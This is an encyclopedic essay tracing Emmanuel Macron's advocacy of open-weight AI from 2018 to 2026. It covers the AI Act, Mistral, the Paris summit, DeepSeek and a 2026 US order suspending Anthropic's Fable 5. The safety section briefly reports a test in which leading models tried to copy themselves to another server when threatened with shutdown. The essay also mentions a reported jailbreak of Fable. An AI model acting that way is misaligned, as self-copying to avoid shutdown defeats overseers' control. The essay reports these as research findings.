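# Emmanuel Macron's public advocacy of open-source AI models

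## Open models and Macron's first positions, 2018 to 2024

Emmanuel Macron, President of France since 2017, argues that Europe should build its own AI and release much of it openly, so that its companies and governments do not depend on a few suppliers in the United States and China. He also presents openness as a way to use AI for the public's benefit. He developed this position over several years. In 2018 he talked about open data and transparent algorithms, and in 2023 he first promised money for open-source language models.

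### What users can do with open and closed models

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, consists mostly of a long list of numbers called weights. During training, a computer runs text through it and adjusts the weights a little each time to improve the model's predictions. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run and alter the model.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls. A hospital that uses such a model sends questions over the internet and gets answers back. Its staff cannot look inside the model, and they can adapt it only in the ways the developer offers. If the developer raises the price, changes the model or stops serving the country, the hospital has to put up with it or go elsewhere. (The same control lets the developer spot and block abuse, which is the core of the safety case against publishing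 the weights of powerful models.)

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. A hospital, for example, can run the model on its own machines without patient records leaving the building. Its engineers can examine the weights and train the model further on the hospital's own documents. The hospital keeps its copy even if the developer goes bankrupt or withdraws the product. The engineers usually cannot find out which texts the developer trained the model on, so they could not rebuild it from scratch. Some licences permit any use, while others forbid commercial use.

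The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in 2024. To meet it, a developer must release the model's weights, the code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a similar model. Belfiore (2026) points out in *Open source ou open weights* that many developers publish only the weights and still call the result open source.

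Macron also uses "open source" loosely, usually to mean open-weight models, since his favourite example, the French developer Mistral AI, has published the weights of many of its models but not the data used to train them. The missing data makes little difference to a buyer who fears losing a supplier, because a downloaded copy keeps working without it, but it matters more to a researcher who wants to know what went into the model.

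### Open data in the 2018 strategy

Macron presented France's first national AI strategy at the Collège de France in Paris on 29 March 2018. According to Campus France's *Artificial intelligence* (2018), he promised €1.5 billion of public money over five years and a research programme coordinated by Inria, the national computer science institute. Much of the plan came from a report by Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament.

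Openness featured throughout the strategy, but it mostly meant open data. Public administrations would release new data sets so that anyone could build AI services on them, as TechCrunch reported in *France wants to become an artificial intelligence hub* (2018). Macron also hoped to start a European debate on "access for general interest purposes to massive private databases", as quoted in PSA BDP's *Macron eyes AI at European level* (2018).

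In a passage of the speech that the French government's *Intelligence Artificielle* (2018) reproduces, Macron compared data sets to networks, whose value grows faster than their size. A single farm's records are worth very little, but a database that pools records from many operators can open up considerable possibilities. The government issued the release in September 2018 to persuade companies to share data, so his argument became a policy of sorts, though it relied on companies' goodwill.

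Macron's second theme was the transparency of algorithms, the rules by which software reaches a decision. He told the magazine *Wired* that the algorithms of the French state, and of companies receiving public funding, would be open. *French President* (2018), a note from the American privacy group EPIC, welcomed his remark that "I have to be confident for my people that there is no bias". For other companies he proposed only pressure. *Tech Must Open Up About Algorithms as AI Takes Hold, Macron Says* (Mawad, 2018) reported his prediction that start-ups would voluntarily explain their algorithms to customers and that the large firms would then have to follow.

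Macron's policy on the state's own software built on a 2016 law that predated his presidency. The law gave anyone subject to an individual administrative decision based on an algorithm the right to be told so and to ask for the main rules by which the algorithm works. It also added source code to the documents that citizens may request. Etalab's *Pour une action publique transparente et collaborative* (2018), the government's plan for 2018 to 2020, promised a guide for administrations on publishing code and five case studies of public algorithms. It presented OpenFisca as the model to follow. Researchers and members of parliament were already using OpenFisca, an open-source program that calculates taxes and benefits, to estimate the effect of reforms.

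None of this amounted to a policy on open models. A company could train a model on every data set the French state had published and still keep the weights to itself. Large language models were also barely discussed in March 2018. Macron came closest when he said, as TechCrunch understood him, that research projects and companies with public financing would have to share everything. Taken literally, that would have covered a model trained with state funds. The official version was narrower. According to Ouvrir la Science's *National plan for Open Science* (2018), published in July, the president had announced compulsory open access for data from publicly funded projects, with exceptions for trade secrets, personal data and material under copyright.

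People disputed from the start whether open data would help French industry. In *Ce que révèle le Rapport Villani*, a long critique from 2018, Olivier Ezratty objected that the more open data are, the less of an edge they give a company, because Google has them too. He thought the Villani report treated data like oil, when they were valuable only to firms with products and customers around the world. By his count, 113 of its 135 proposals concerned only the French market. He also noted that the organisers had streamed the launch conference on YouTube rather than on Dailymotion, its struggling French rival.

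The objection is strong, and it also applies to open models, because a published French model is as useful to a competitor in California as to one in Lyon. Mission Villani's *Le rapport Villani en 10 pages* (2018) gave a partial answer. It argued that France and Europe would not necessarily find their place through a "European Google" and had to invent their own approach, starting with a shared European supply of data. On that view, it matters less who else can use the data, so long as Europeans can. Macron later sounded much keener on having a European Google.

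### From open data to European champions

ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and by the following summer people in Paris were asking who in Europe could build something comparable. In June 2023, Macron took questions from four entrepreneurs on stage at VivaTech, the annual technology fair in Paris. The first was Arthur Mensch, chief executive of Mistral AI, which was a few weeks old and had just raised €105 million. Mensch said that France and Europe should not depend too much on their partners for such an important technology. He asked how they planned to let European champions emerge, and said that the AI law then before the European Parliament risked hampering innovation. Macron's answer lasted 16 minutes, according to French Tech Journal's *In The Spotlight* (2023). He told Mensch that France was well placed in continental Europe but a little behind the British, and that the Americans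 and Chinese were moving much faster than either.

He had money to announce:

- €40 million for open-source large language models, according to OpenForum Europe, a think tank that promotes open technology. Macron also spoke of models for the French language, but the think tank gives no separate sum for them.
- €500 million to create AI champions, through regional clusters of universities and companies and two or three centres of world rank, according to IO+'s *France tries to claim its spot in the AI battlefield*.
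- A further €500 million, half of it from the European Union, for an exascale supercomputer, a machine able to perform a billion billion operations a second.

This was the first time Macron put a figure on open-source AI. The sum was small, at less than two-fifths of what investors had just put into Mistral and 8 per cent of the sum for champions. It marked a change from 2018, because the state would now help pay for models as well as the data used to train them. The second phase of the national strategy listed "digital commons" for generative AI among its aims, meaning shared resources on which any French developer could build.

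His other remarks that week were about size and speed. The Decoder's *France will "invest like crazy" into AI* reported that he promised to "invest like crazy" and wanted France to produce two or three global leaders in AI. He did not seem worried about human extinction, which several well-known researchers had warned of that spring, judging by Fortune's *France President Emmanuel Macron isn’t worried about A.I. destroying humanity* (2023).

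By May 2024 Macron's focus had shifted almost entirely to European AI champions. On 21 May he met AI researchers and founders at the Élysée Palace and confirmed that close to €2.5 billion of France 2030, the state's investment plan, would go to AI, according to the French government's *France 2030* (2024). Two days later he told CNBC that it was "insane" for the world's technology giants to come only from China and the United States. "We need much more European big players", he said, and he thought Mistral could be one. TNW's *Macron* (2024) adds that he praised H, a Paris start-up that had just raised $220 million, and spoke of "Europeanising" AI, beginning with Germany.

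Companies qualified for this list by their size and location. Macron does not mention openness in the remarks TNW quotes, and a European giant with closed models would have met his wish as well as one with open models. Promoting open models can help build European champions, since a small developer that gives away good models gains users it could never afford to reach by advertising. But the two aims can conflict once the developer needs revenue. Some outsiders also doubted that the champions would emerge. Noah Greene, of the Center for a New American Security in Washington, told the German broadcaster DW that the United States had led for so long that investors preferred to put their money there.

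### The dispute over the AI Act

Between those two appearances, Macron's government fought over the law that Mensch had complained about on stage. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021 to regulate AI systems according to their use. A system that sorts job applications would face strict rules, while a spam filter would face hardly any. ChatGPT complicated this approach because its underlying model had no single use.

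The European Parliament responded in June 2023 by adopting a position that would put duties on the developers of "foundation models", large models that others adapt to many purposes. These developers would have to assess and reduce risks, check their training data and register their models. The duties would apply whether the developer sold the model as a service or gave it away under an open-source licence.

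Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states then moved towards a tiered compromise that would place the heavier duties only on the most powerful models. In November France, Germany and Italy opposed it. They proposed in a joint paper that the law regulate only applications, with foundation models subject to "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards, short documents setting out what a model can do, where it fails and how its makers tested it. There would be no fines at first, though sanctions might follow repeated breaches.

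Mistral wanted much the same. Mensch argued that lawmakers should regulate how others use general-purpose models, not the models themselves, as Henshall recounts in a profile for *TIME*. The case for this is that a model's developer cannot foresee every use, while a company that puts the model into a recruitment tool knows what it is for. But that company cannot repair a fault it cannot see, and only the developer knows how the model was made. If the developer has no obligations, the whole burden falls on the smaller firms that build on its model, many of them European.

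The three governments lost on the main point, because the deal that negotiators struck on the night of 8 December 2023 contained binding rules for what the law now calls general-purpose AI models, and stricter rules for a top tier of them. Macron attacked the deal in Toulouse three days later. He said Europe could regulate faster and harder than its competitors, but would end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented. He pointed out that the British, whom he considered level with France, would have no such rules for foundation models. He wanted regular reviews so that Europe could change course if it lost its pioneers. He objected on behalf of European developers in general, open or closed. France held out into the new year, then joined the other member states in approving the text on 2 February 2024.

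Open-source developers did get something out of the final law. Every developer of a general-purpose model has four basic duties, and a developer who releases a model openly escapes two of them:

| Duty | Openly released model below the systemic-risk tier |
|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation on training and testing, for the authorities on request | Lifted |
| Give documentation to companies that build the model into their products | Lifted |
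| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Remains |
| Publish a summary of the content used for training | Remains |

Developers outside the Union who release models openly also do not have to appoint a representative inside it. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets others use, change and redistribute the model. This is close to the open-weight standard and well short of the Open Source Initiative's, since developers do not have to publish the training code. Lawmakers kept the two remaining duties because, as they reasoned in the preamble, publishing weights need not reveal much about the training data or how the developer dealt with copyright.

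The relief does not apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to do large-scale damage to public health, safety or fundamental rights across the Union. The law presumes this risk for any model whose training took more than 10^25 operations. The exascale machine that Macron had promised at VivaTech, running at full speed, would need nearly four months to perform that many. The developer of a model over this threshold must notify the Commission and may try to show that the model poses no such risk. Unless it succeeds, it must meet all the basic duties, evaluate the model, including by red-teaming (trying to make it cause harm or fail), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

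Lawmakers gave two reasons for ending the exemption at that threshold. Making a model transparent does not make it less dangerous, so an open licence alone cannot excuse a developer from addressing the danger. Developers may also find it harder to fix problems after releasing the weights, because they cannot recall the copies. Open developers therefore take on more obligations once their models grow past the threshold. The number of operations is a crude measure because it reflects the effort that went into a model rather than what the model can do, so the law lets the Commission adjust the threshold.

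These duties took effect on 2 August 2025. In guidelines published the month before, the Commission read the exemption strictly, excluding models whose licences forbid commercial use and models available only for payment. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments chiefly meant to postpone the rules for high-risk uses. The proposal did not change the open-source exemption or the threshold.

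### Mistral's closed flagship

On 26 February 2024, eleven weeks after the December deal, Mistral launched Mistral Large, its most capable model to date, without publishing the weights. It also announced a partnership with Microsoft that day. According to Henshall, Microsoft would offer Mistral's models to its cloud customers and give Mistral access to its computing power. A French hospital that wanted Mistral's best model was now in much the same position as an OpenAI customer. It could send questions to someone else's server, and if it bought access through Microsoft, its supplier was also American.

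Within days, Mireille Clapot, a deputy from Macron's Renaissance party, asked the government in the National Assembly what it thought of Mistral's "renoncement à l'open source" (abandonment of open source) and its deal with Microsoft. Clapot wanted AI to be accessible to all through digital commons. She also wanted European training data, so that chatbots would credit the invention of the aeroplane to the Frenchman Clément Ader instead of the Wright brothers.

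Marina Ferrari, the secretary of state for digital affairs, disputed that Mistral had given anything up. In the exchange recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Intelligence artificielle*, she replied that the company had openly followed a "hybrid" course from the start, with some open-source products and some commercial ones. She called the partnership good news. Microsoft had allied itself with OpenAI and Amazon had invested in Anthropic, she said, but France had no giant able to finance a developer on that scale, so a young French company had done well to win such a partner. She added that Mistral meant to sell through many channels, which would reduce the risk of economic concentration.

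Mensch himself replied that Mistral remained committed to open-weight models and that commercial sales would pay for the research behind them. He asked for patience and pointed out how few chips the company had. Mistral partly followed through that April, when it released the weights of another large model, Mixtral 8x22B, under a licence that allows any use. Mensch continued to argue for openness, telling *TIME* later in the year, "I don't see any risk associated with open sourcing models". But the weights of Mistral Large stayed on the company's servers and Microsoft's, and Ferrari's reply to Clapot had not addressed what a French administration should do if either company withdrew the model.

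## The Paris summit and public interest AI, 2025

On 10 and 11 February 2025 Macron hosted the AI Action Summit at the Grand Palais in Paris, with the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, as co-chair. It was the third summit in a series that the British government began at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The British had capped attendance at 100 people and limited the agenda to the safety of advanced models, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Macron brought together more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries and wanted them to discuss investment, adoption and access.

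### What Macron said about open models

India TV's *Paris AI summit* (2025) reported beforehand that France meant to use the summit to promote open-source systems and its clean electricity for data centres. Yet Macron did not mention open-source AI in his speech on the first evening. The official text, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), is mostly about money and electricity. He announced €109 billion of private investment in France, much of it for data centres, and said that nuclear power could run them. He urged European companies to "buy European". When he spoke of working "in an open world", he meant doing business with American, Chinese and Indian companies.

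He had made the same argument a few days earlier in an interview with CNN's *Quest Means Business* (2025). He said Europe was "not in the race today" and that unless it caught up, it would use AI invented in the United States or China without controlling its own. His answer was lighter regulation, more investment and protection for European producers, rather than open-weight models, which could also address that worry.

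On the second day, Macron came closer to the subject of open-source models when he asked for "just and open access to these innovations for the entire planet", as quoted in *France's Macron calls for equal access to AI for all nations* (2025), from The Express Tribune. But a country can get access to AI by paying for a closed model, so he was not necessarily asking developers to publish model weights.

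Macron's staff told reporters that a new partnership would give "trusted" AI developers and users open-source access to databases, software and other tools, according to the Macau Daily Times. The word "trusted" seems at odds with "open-source", because an open-source licence does not let the publisher choose its users. The staff also wanted to draw attention away from the race to build better-than-human AI through sheer computing power, and a Chinese company had just given them a good example of another approach.

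### The lesson of DeepSeek

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that worked through problems step by step before answering. It came close to OpenAI's best public model on tests of mathematics and programming, and DeepSeek said it had built R1 for far less than its American rivals spent. The next day President Trump announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American AI infrastructure. A Politico article reproduced in Kritik Bakış's *The 15 days that upended Macron's vision for European AI* (2025) describes how Stargate discouraged French technologists and DeepSeek then revived their hopes.

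Justin Vaïsse gave the clearest account of the lesson Macron's circle drew from this. He heads the Paris Peace Forum, a non-profit that helped to organise the summit, and said that the Americans had used brute force while the Chinese had done better with less. He compared them to one army that storms a fortress and another that then gets in by a back door.

The argument is that a pioneer spends heavily to find out which methods work, including on many that fail. Some of what it learns then reaches everyone else through research papers, published weights and its models' answers, so a latecomer can skip most of the failures. On this view, because Europe has less money and fewer chips than the United States, it should build on what others have found and publish its own work in turn.

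DeepSeek's R1 supports much of this. The company published the model's weights under a licence that allows any use, and a paper explaining its method, but not the training data. It also released six smaller models, made by training open-weight models from Meta and Alibaba on R1's answers. Engineers call this distillation, and the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri, 2025) described it as an increasingly popular way to extract another model's capabilities. A small team can use it to get a fairly strong model without paying for the original research.

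DeepSeek still needed a lot of hardware. It said the final training of V3, the model on which it built R1, took 2,048 Nvidia chips nearly two months, at a rental price of about $5.6 million. That figure, which newspapers repeated widely, left out earlier research and trial runs. The company also needed exceptional engineers, because Nvidia had slowed the links between these chips to comply with American export rules, and DeepSeek's staff had to write software to get around the bottleneck.

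A European developer could probably have done what DeepSeek did. Mistral had raised about €600 million in 2024, more than enough for a training run of that size, and it did not face the export limits that DeepSeek did. Vaïsse thought it a shame that Europeans had not found the back door first. Publishing weights saves money for the next developer, who can start from the published model. It does not make the original training cheaper, although RFI, the French public broadcaster, reported that being open-source made both Mistral and DeepSeek more efficient at training models.

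DeepSeek also complicated Macron's wish for European champions, because a French hospital could now download a strong model for free and had less reason to pay Mistral. Ataman and Quest noted in *Europe 'not in the AI race today,' French President Macron says* that the cheap Chinese competitor had put pressure on Mistral. According to the Politico article, people in French technology disagreed over whether DeepSeek had vindicated Mistral's approach or put the company out of business.

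Bruno Bonnell, who ran the France 2030 investment plan, raised a different concern, asking whether the French wanted every chatbot's answers to come "through the prism of Chinese or American cultures". Open weights partly address this concern. R1 avoided subjects that the Chinese government censors, but within a month the American company Perplexity had retrained it to discuss them and published the result. A French laboratory could have done the same, but it would still have depended on Chinese developers for the next model.

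Piquard's *IA : avec l'annonce de « 109 milliards d'euros d'investissements » privés* reports that on French television the night before the summit, Macron called the €109 billion France's equivalent of Stargate. Europe then held only 3 to 5 per cent of the world's computing power, and Macron wanted to build 20 per cent of its data centres. His office was promoting frugal AI as a way to avoid the computing race while he was raising money to enter it. These positions are compatible, because even a frugal developer needs thousands of chips, but DeepSeek's example is a reason to buy fewer.

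### The statement on "open AI models"

The AI Action Summit produced a joint statement of about two pages, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The signatories wrote that their actions rested on science, policy standards and "solutions – focusing on open AI models in compliance with countries frameworks".

This commits the signatories to very little. They did not define an open model, so a government could apply the phrase to anything from a fully documented system to a bare set of weights. The French government had listed an "Open Weight Definition" among the project results on show at the summit, but the signatories did not include one in their statement. They also did not promise to fund, buy or publish open models. The words "in compliance with countries frameworks" let each government keep its own laws, including any that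 restrict the release of weights. The statement was not legally binding either. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025), dated three days before the summit, records the member states' approval of an "NBI", or non-binding instrument.

Still, 58 countries, including China and India, signed a text that favoured open models, as did the European Union and the African Union Commission, according to the list published by the Prime Minister of Canada. Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open-weight models, also signed.

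The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the summit's declaration. A British spokesperson said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address harder questions of national security. The American government gave no exact reason, but CSIS reports that it disliked the emphasis on multilateral bodies and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. In his speech to the summit, Vice President JD Vance warned Europeans against heavy regulation. None of these objections was about open models, so the refusals are weak evidence of how either government saw Macron's case for them.

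### Current AI

The signatories announced one concrete project to support openness, a "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator" with nine founding members: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. They used "public interest AI" to mean tools and data built for shared social goals rather than mainly for profit. Current AI, a partnership of governments, foundations and companies, launched at the summit to fund such work.

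Current AI planned to spend money on opening up valuable data sets in fields such as health and education, supporting open standards and tools, and developing ways to audit AI systems, according to the MacArthur Foundation, one of its funders. Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy in charge of the summit, gave AlphaFold as an example of what public data can do. Google DeepMind built this model, which predicts the shapes of proteins, on a public database that biologists had filled over decades. The example also shows the limit of open data, since a large American-owned company had the means to exploit the database first.

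Current AI started with $400 million and hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years. Its launch announcement, *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), presents the $400 million as a joint investment by the French government, other governments, philanthropies and companies. Google and Salesforce were among the companies. Gulf News' *11 tech bosses back launch of 'public interest' AI partnership* names Germany, Finland, Chile and Nigeria as the other contributing governments. Headlines about a $400 million non-profit "backed by France" can give the false impression that France paid for all of it.

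Before the summit, Bouverot said that partner governments would supply half of the money, industry a quarter and philanthropy a quarter. If the founders kept to that split, the governments contributed $200 million in total, and France contributed only part of that. The full $400 million was less than 0.5 per cent of the private investment that Macron announced the same week.

Results have been slow. In 2026 The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind* reported that Current AI had only just started spending. Its chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, wanted to create a "public option" for AI, free to everyone like the World Wide Web. Its most tangible product so far is a prototype device, which is still far from a public alternative to ChatGPT. Current AI developed the device with Bhashini, the Indian government's language technology programme. Digital Watch's *Inclusive AI* describes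 a demonstration in which the device answered spoken questions without an internet connection and supported more than 22 languages. A farmer with poor reception could use such a device, but only because its makers could install the models on it.

### The dispute over safety

Many researchers left Paris angry that the organisers had pushed AI risk aside. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, criticised the summit in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. At the previous summit, in Seoul, companies had promised to publish plans for keeping their models safe. In Paris, he wrote, people had to present this work in hotels around the city, and the organisers relegated discussion of the new International AI Safety Report, which about a hundred experts had worked on, to a back room. In his view, the organisers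 had removed risk from the agenda rather than just given it a lower priority.

Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, complained that Paris had "guillotined" the process begun at Bletchley. According to *'Devoid of any meaning'* (Davies, 2025), he also blamed the refusals to sign on the statement's weakness. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, whose concerns were quite different, thought the statement neglected harms that AI was already causing.

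Critics often recall that the summit dismissed existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy or permanently disempower humanity, as science fiction. The remark was Bouverot's, not Macron's. "It is high time that we move from science fiction to the real world", she said at the opening, as quoted in China Daily's *AI action summit opens in Paris* (2025). She did not name existential risk there, but she had been plainer in an interview before the summit, saying that Bletchley had taken place during "a bit of a science fiction moment" and that there was no evidence that AI could escape human control. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, also recall banners in the main hall that read "AI Science, not Science Fiction".

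Bouverot defended France's approach as a broadening of the discussion, with safety considered alongside jobs, culture, public interest AI and global governance. She argued that companies had already made plenty of commitments, and that it was better to make these fit together than to ask for more. The philosopher Mark MacCarthy went further, arguing in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (MacCarthy, 2025) that talk of extinction had distracted governments from real dangers, such as AI that helps amateurs make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

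Broadening the agenda was reasonable, since most countries had had no say at Bletchley and many of them cared more about access than about extinction. The claim that there was no evidence was weaker. Two months earlier Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, had reported that leading models sometimes tried to copy themselves to another server when threatened with shutdown in a fictional scenario. The attempts failed and the setting was artificial, but this was evidence of a kind. MacCarthy's argument does not really support the organisers' position either, because the dangers he wanted governments to take seriously were among those that Bletchley had addressed and that the companies' safety plans were meant to deal with.

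In the statement's short paragraph on "Trust and Safety", the signatories praised the earlier summits and promised to keep working on transparency and on risks to the integrity of information. The signatories favoured open models but did not discuss whether some might be too dangerous to publish, or who should decide. Macron took up safety in November 2026 with a voluntary declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

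### Mistral Compute and Nvidia's chips

On 11 June 2025 Macron returned to VivaTech to celebrate a deal between Mistral and Nvidia, the American company whose chips most AI developers use. Mistral would build a cloud platform, Mistral Compute, on Nvidia processors and open it in early 2026. European companies could then rent computing power and run AI without going through Amazon or Microsoft. Macron called it "our fight for sovereignty, for strategic autonomy", according to Computer Weekly's *France is committed to AI, says president Macron*. He still wanted to work with American, Chinese and Korean companies, but by choice rather than dependence.

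The platform removes the kind of dependence that came with Mistral's 2024 Microsoft deal, because a French company runs the servers. Customers that run an open-weight model there can also move it elsewhere, but those that use Mistral's closed models have only replaced a foreign supplier with a French one. At VivaTech, Macron was enthusiastic about the French supplier, and his quoted remarks would have applied equally to a platform that offered only closed models.

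The chips are harder to replace. If the United States stopped exports, chips already in French data centres would keep working, as would any open-weight models running on them. A hospital could keep using its existing model for years, but Mistral needs new chips to train the new models that keep it competitive. China has already faced such restrictions: DeepSeek used chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with American export rules, and the American government then tightened the rules to ban those chips too.

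Open weights reduce dependence on Nvidia a little, because anyone who has them can adapt the model to another manufacturer's chips. But in 2025 the obvious alternatives to Nvidia were also American. Macron seemed aware of the problem. In his February speech he had proposed a partial remedy, partnerships with American and Asian companies to manufacture more chips in France.

Macron urged French and European companies to use the platform, much as he had told them in February to buy European. Michael Jackson, an American investor living in Paris, told Politico that France made such appeals with every new technology. He pointed to Qwant, a search engine, and Gaia-X, a European cloud project, neither of which had become the champion its backers hoped for. He said a company like Mercedes needed the best provider and would not choose one just because it was local. Mistral still went ahead. In a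 later interview posted on Dailymotion, the company put its capital spending for the year at around a billion, for Mistral Compute, and said it expected its revenue to pass a billion by the end of the same year.

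## The case for independence from American and Chinese models, 2026

In early 2025 Macron worried mainly that Europe was behind, but by November he was describing the problem as one of power. He told a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin that Europe refused to be a "vassal" of American and Chinese technology companies, and he asked for a stronger "European preference", according to an AFP report in Daily Sabah (2025). Seven months later an American government order took the developer Anthropic's most powerful models offline worldwide, which gave him a much better example than any he had used before.

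### Independence without open models in Delhi

India hosted the successor to the Paris summit in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. On 18 February Macron said at a medical institute there that France, India and Europe did not want to be "totally dependent" on American and Chinese models. Lokmat Times' *India, France share "same objective" on AI innovation* (2026) also reports that he admitted they might trail the United States and China but insisted they were still competing. Business Today's *'We don't want to be dependent on US or Chinese model'* (2026) reports that he also called the race to build ever larger computing facilities unsustainable.

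Macron's keynote the next day was about independence, and Mistral was his main European example. He said India had chosen small models that run on a phone, while Europe had invested in large ones. He put Mistral's value at €12 billion and praised its plans for a European cloud. He also said no country had to be just a market where foreign companies sell models and collect citizens' data.

Macron did not mention open-source or open-weight models in his keynote, judging by the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron* (2026). He used the word "open" for India's public payment and identity systems, and for a translation device from Current AI, the partnership launched in Paris. Others at the summit advocated openness in AI more directly. Narendra Modi said that AI would benefit the world "only when it is shared", and that millions of young people could make open code safer,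 according to PM India's published text (2026). Arthur Mensch of Mistral urged countries to own their infrastructure and embrace open source, as French Tech Journal reported. In Paris, Groupe d'études géopolitiques' *Towards An Open, Resilient, Non Aligned AI* (2026) had called for a new non-aligned movement built around open AI.

So in February Macron was still arguing for European models without saying whether anyone should be able to download them.

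### Eighteen days without Fable

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export control directive from the American government that barred all foreign nationals from using two models, Claude Fable 5 and the more tightly restricted Mythos 5. The ban also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

The US government cited national security in its letter but gave no details. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) attributes the decision to a reported "jailbreak", a way to bypass the model's safeguards. According to the company, the technique was essentially asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic complied but objected that such a narrow finding should not lead to the recall of a model used by hundreds of millions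 of people.

The government therefore decided to exclude foreigners, but Anthropic chose to switch the models off for everybody. *Europe frets over American AI as the tech world descends on France* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company found the order impractical to enforce selectively on a shared cloud. American customers lost Fable too, although French commentators often described the episode as a cut-off of Europe or of non-Americans. Anthropic's other models kept working everywhere.

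The US government eased the restrictions in stages, first letting Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of approved organisations in late June. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the order, and Fable returned the next day (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*, 2026). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that his government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). It was still unclear what Anthropic had changed (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026).

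### What a hospital loses and what it keeps

Suppose a hospital in Lyon uses Fable to draft discharge letters, sending doctors' notes to Anthropic's servers. On the morning of 13 June, its requests fail. The hospital still has its patient records and the instructions its engineers wrote for the model, and it can switch to an older Claude model the same day. But the engineers wrote those instructions for Fable and checked Fable's drafts for mistakes, so they have to repeat the checks on the older model before doctors can rely on it. Nobody can tell them how long the interruption will last.

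A ministry might be worse off. If it used Fable to look for weaknesses in its own software, an older model may miss some of them, and attackers could exploit those during the 18 days. A ministry that had built Fable into agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, would also have to find out which tasks the substitute could complete. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* described the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls and told companies to consider whether they needed to check the nationality of their own AI users.

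If the hospital had been running an open-weight model on its own machines, nothing would have happened on 13 June. Washington can order an American developer to stop offering downloads, but it cannot delete a copy already in Lyon. The hospital would also have kept any further training it had given the model, and its engineers would have had nothing to recheck.

This protection has drawbacks. Anthropic does not publish Fable's weights, so the hospital would have had to use a different, probably weaker model from the start. It would also have had to pay people to maintain the system. If it rented servers from an American cloud company, a similar order could still have shut the model down. Many institutions may be better off using the best closed model and keeping an open-weight one installed as a backup, much as hospitals keep a generator. That is a good argument for open weights, but the backup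 does not have to be European.

### Macron's answer in June

On 14 June, two days after the order, Macron spoke at an Indian technology event in Nice. "In recent days we have seen the temptation to close up the AI models", he said, and to make them "a power tool". France and India, by contrast, believed in "open models for the greater good", as quoted in The Tribune's *Shared ambition of reliable, open, safe AI* (2026). He was now making a single argument for independence and open models. He was slightly unfair to the Americans, since Fable had been a closed model from the start and the order changed only who could use it. But such an order can cut customers off from a closed model.

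Macron returned to the subject on Friday 19 June, when Fable had been off for a week. He spoke at an Élysée reception for the tenth anniversary of VivaTech, according to the caption in BTA's *France Politics* (2026). He called for support for open source and asked Europeans to "prefer European tech" so that they would not end up as consumers of technology made by others, according to Lellouche's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à soutenir l'open source* (2026).

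His government already had a programme for the second request, "Choose European Tech", which extends a French scheme that encourages large buyers to order from start-ups. It brings together companies, public agencies and ministries, and La French Tech (2026) lists Belgium, Germany, Bulgaria, Spain, Portugal, the Czech Republic, Romania and Serbia among the participating countries. Meanwhile, the European Commission was starting its own work on a European preference.

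The French AI and Digital Council, a government advisory body, drew much the same lesson as Macron. Its *Dependence Day?*, published on 15 June 2026, called the suspension a further step towards making such cut-offs normal and argued for an "open European digital autonomy". Later that month, Axios reported that OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers, which gave some support to the council's expectation of more cut-offs.

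Other politicians wanted better access to American models. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* (2026) reported that leaders at the G7 summit in Évian that week discussed a "trusted partner" status that would let allies bypass the block. This would have restored service faster than any European model could replace it, but Washington would still have decided which allies qualified. Austria asked Brussels to explore bringing Anthropic to the European Union. FW.MEDIA's *L'Autriche invite Bruxelles à explorer une implantation d'Anthropic dans l'Union européenne* (2026) called the idea bold and unlikely to succeed.

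The journalist Isabelle Szczepanski (2026) argued in *Fable 5* that Europe had plenty of strategies, plans and rhetoric but lacked the technological results that would free it from decisions made elsewhere. She noted that the Commission had presented its package on technological sovereignty only days before it had to comment on a decision taken in Washington. Her criticism applies to Macron as much as to Brussels, since he had been promising European champions for three years. He could answer that 18 days without Fable would have done more harm if Mistral had not existed. But Europe still lacked the result she had in mind, an equivalent model to offer Fable's users.

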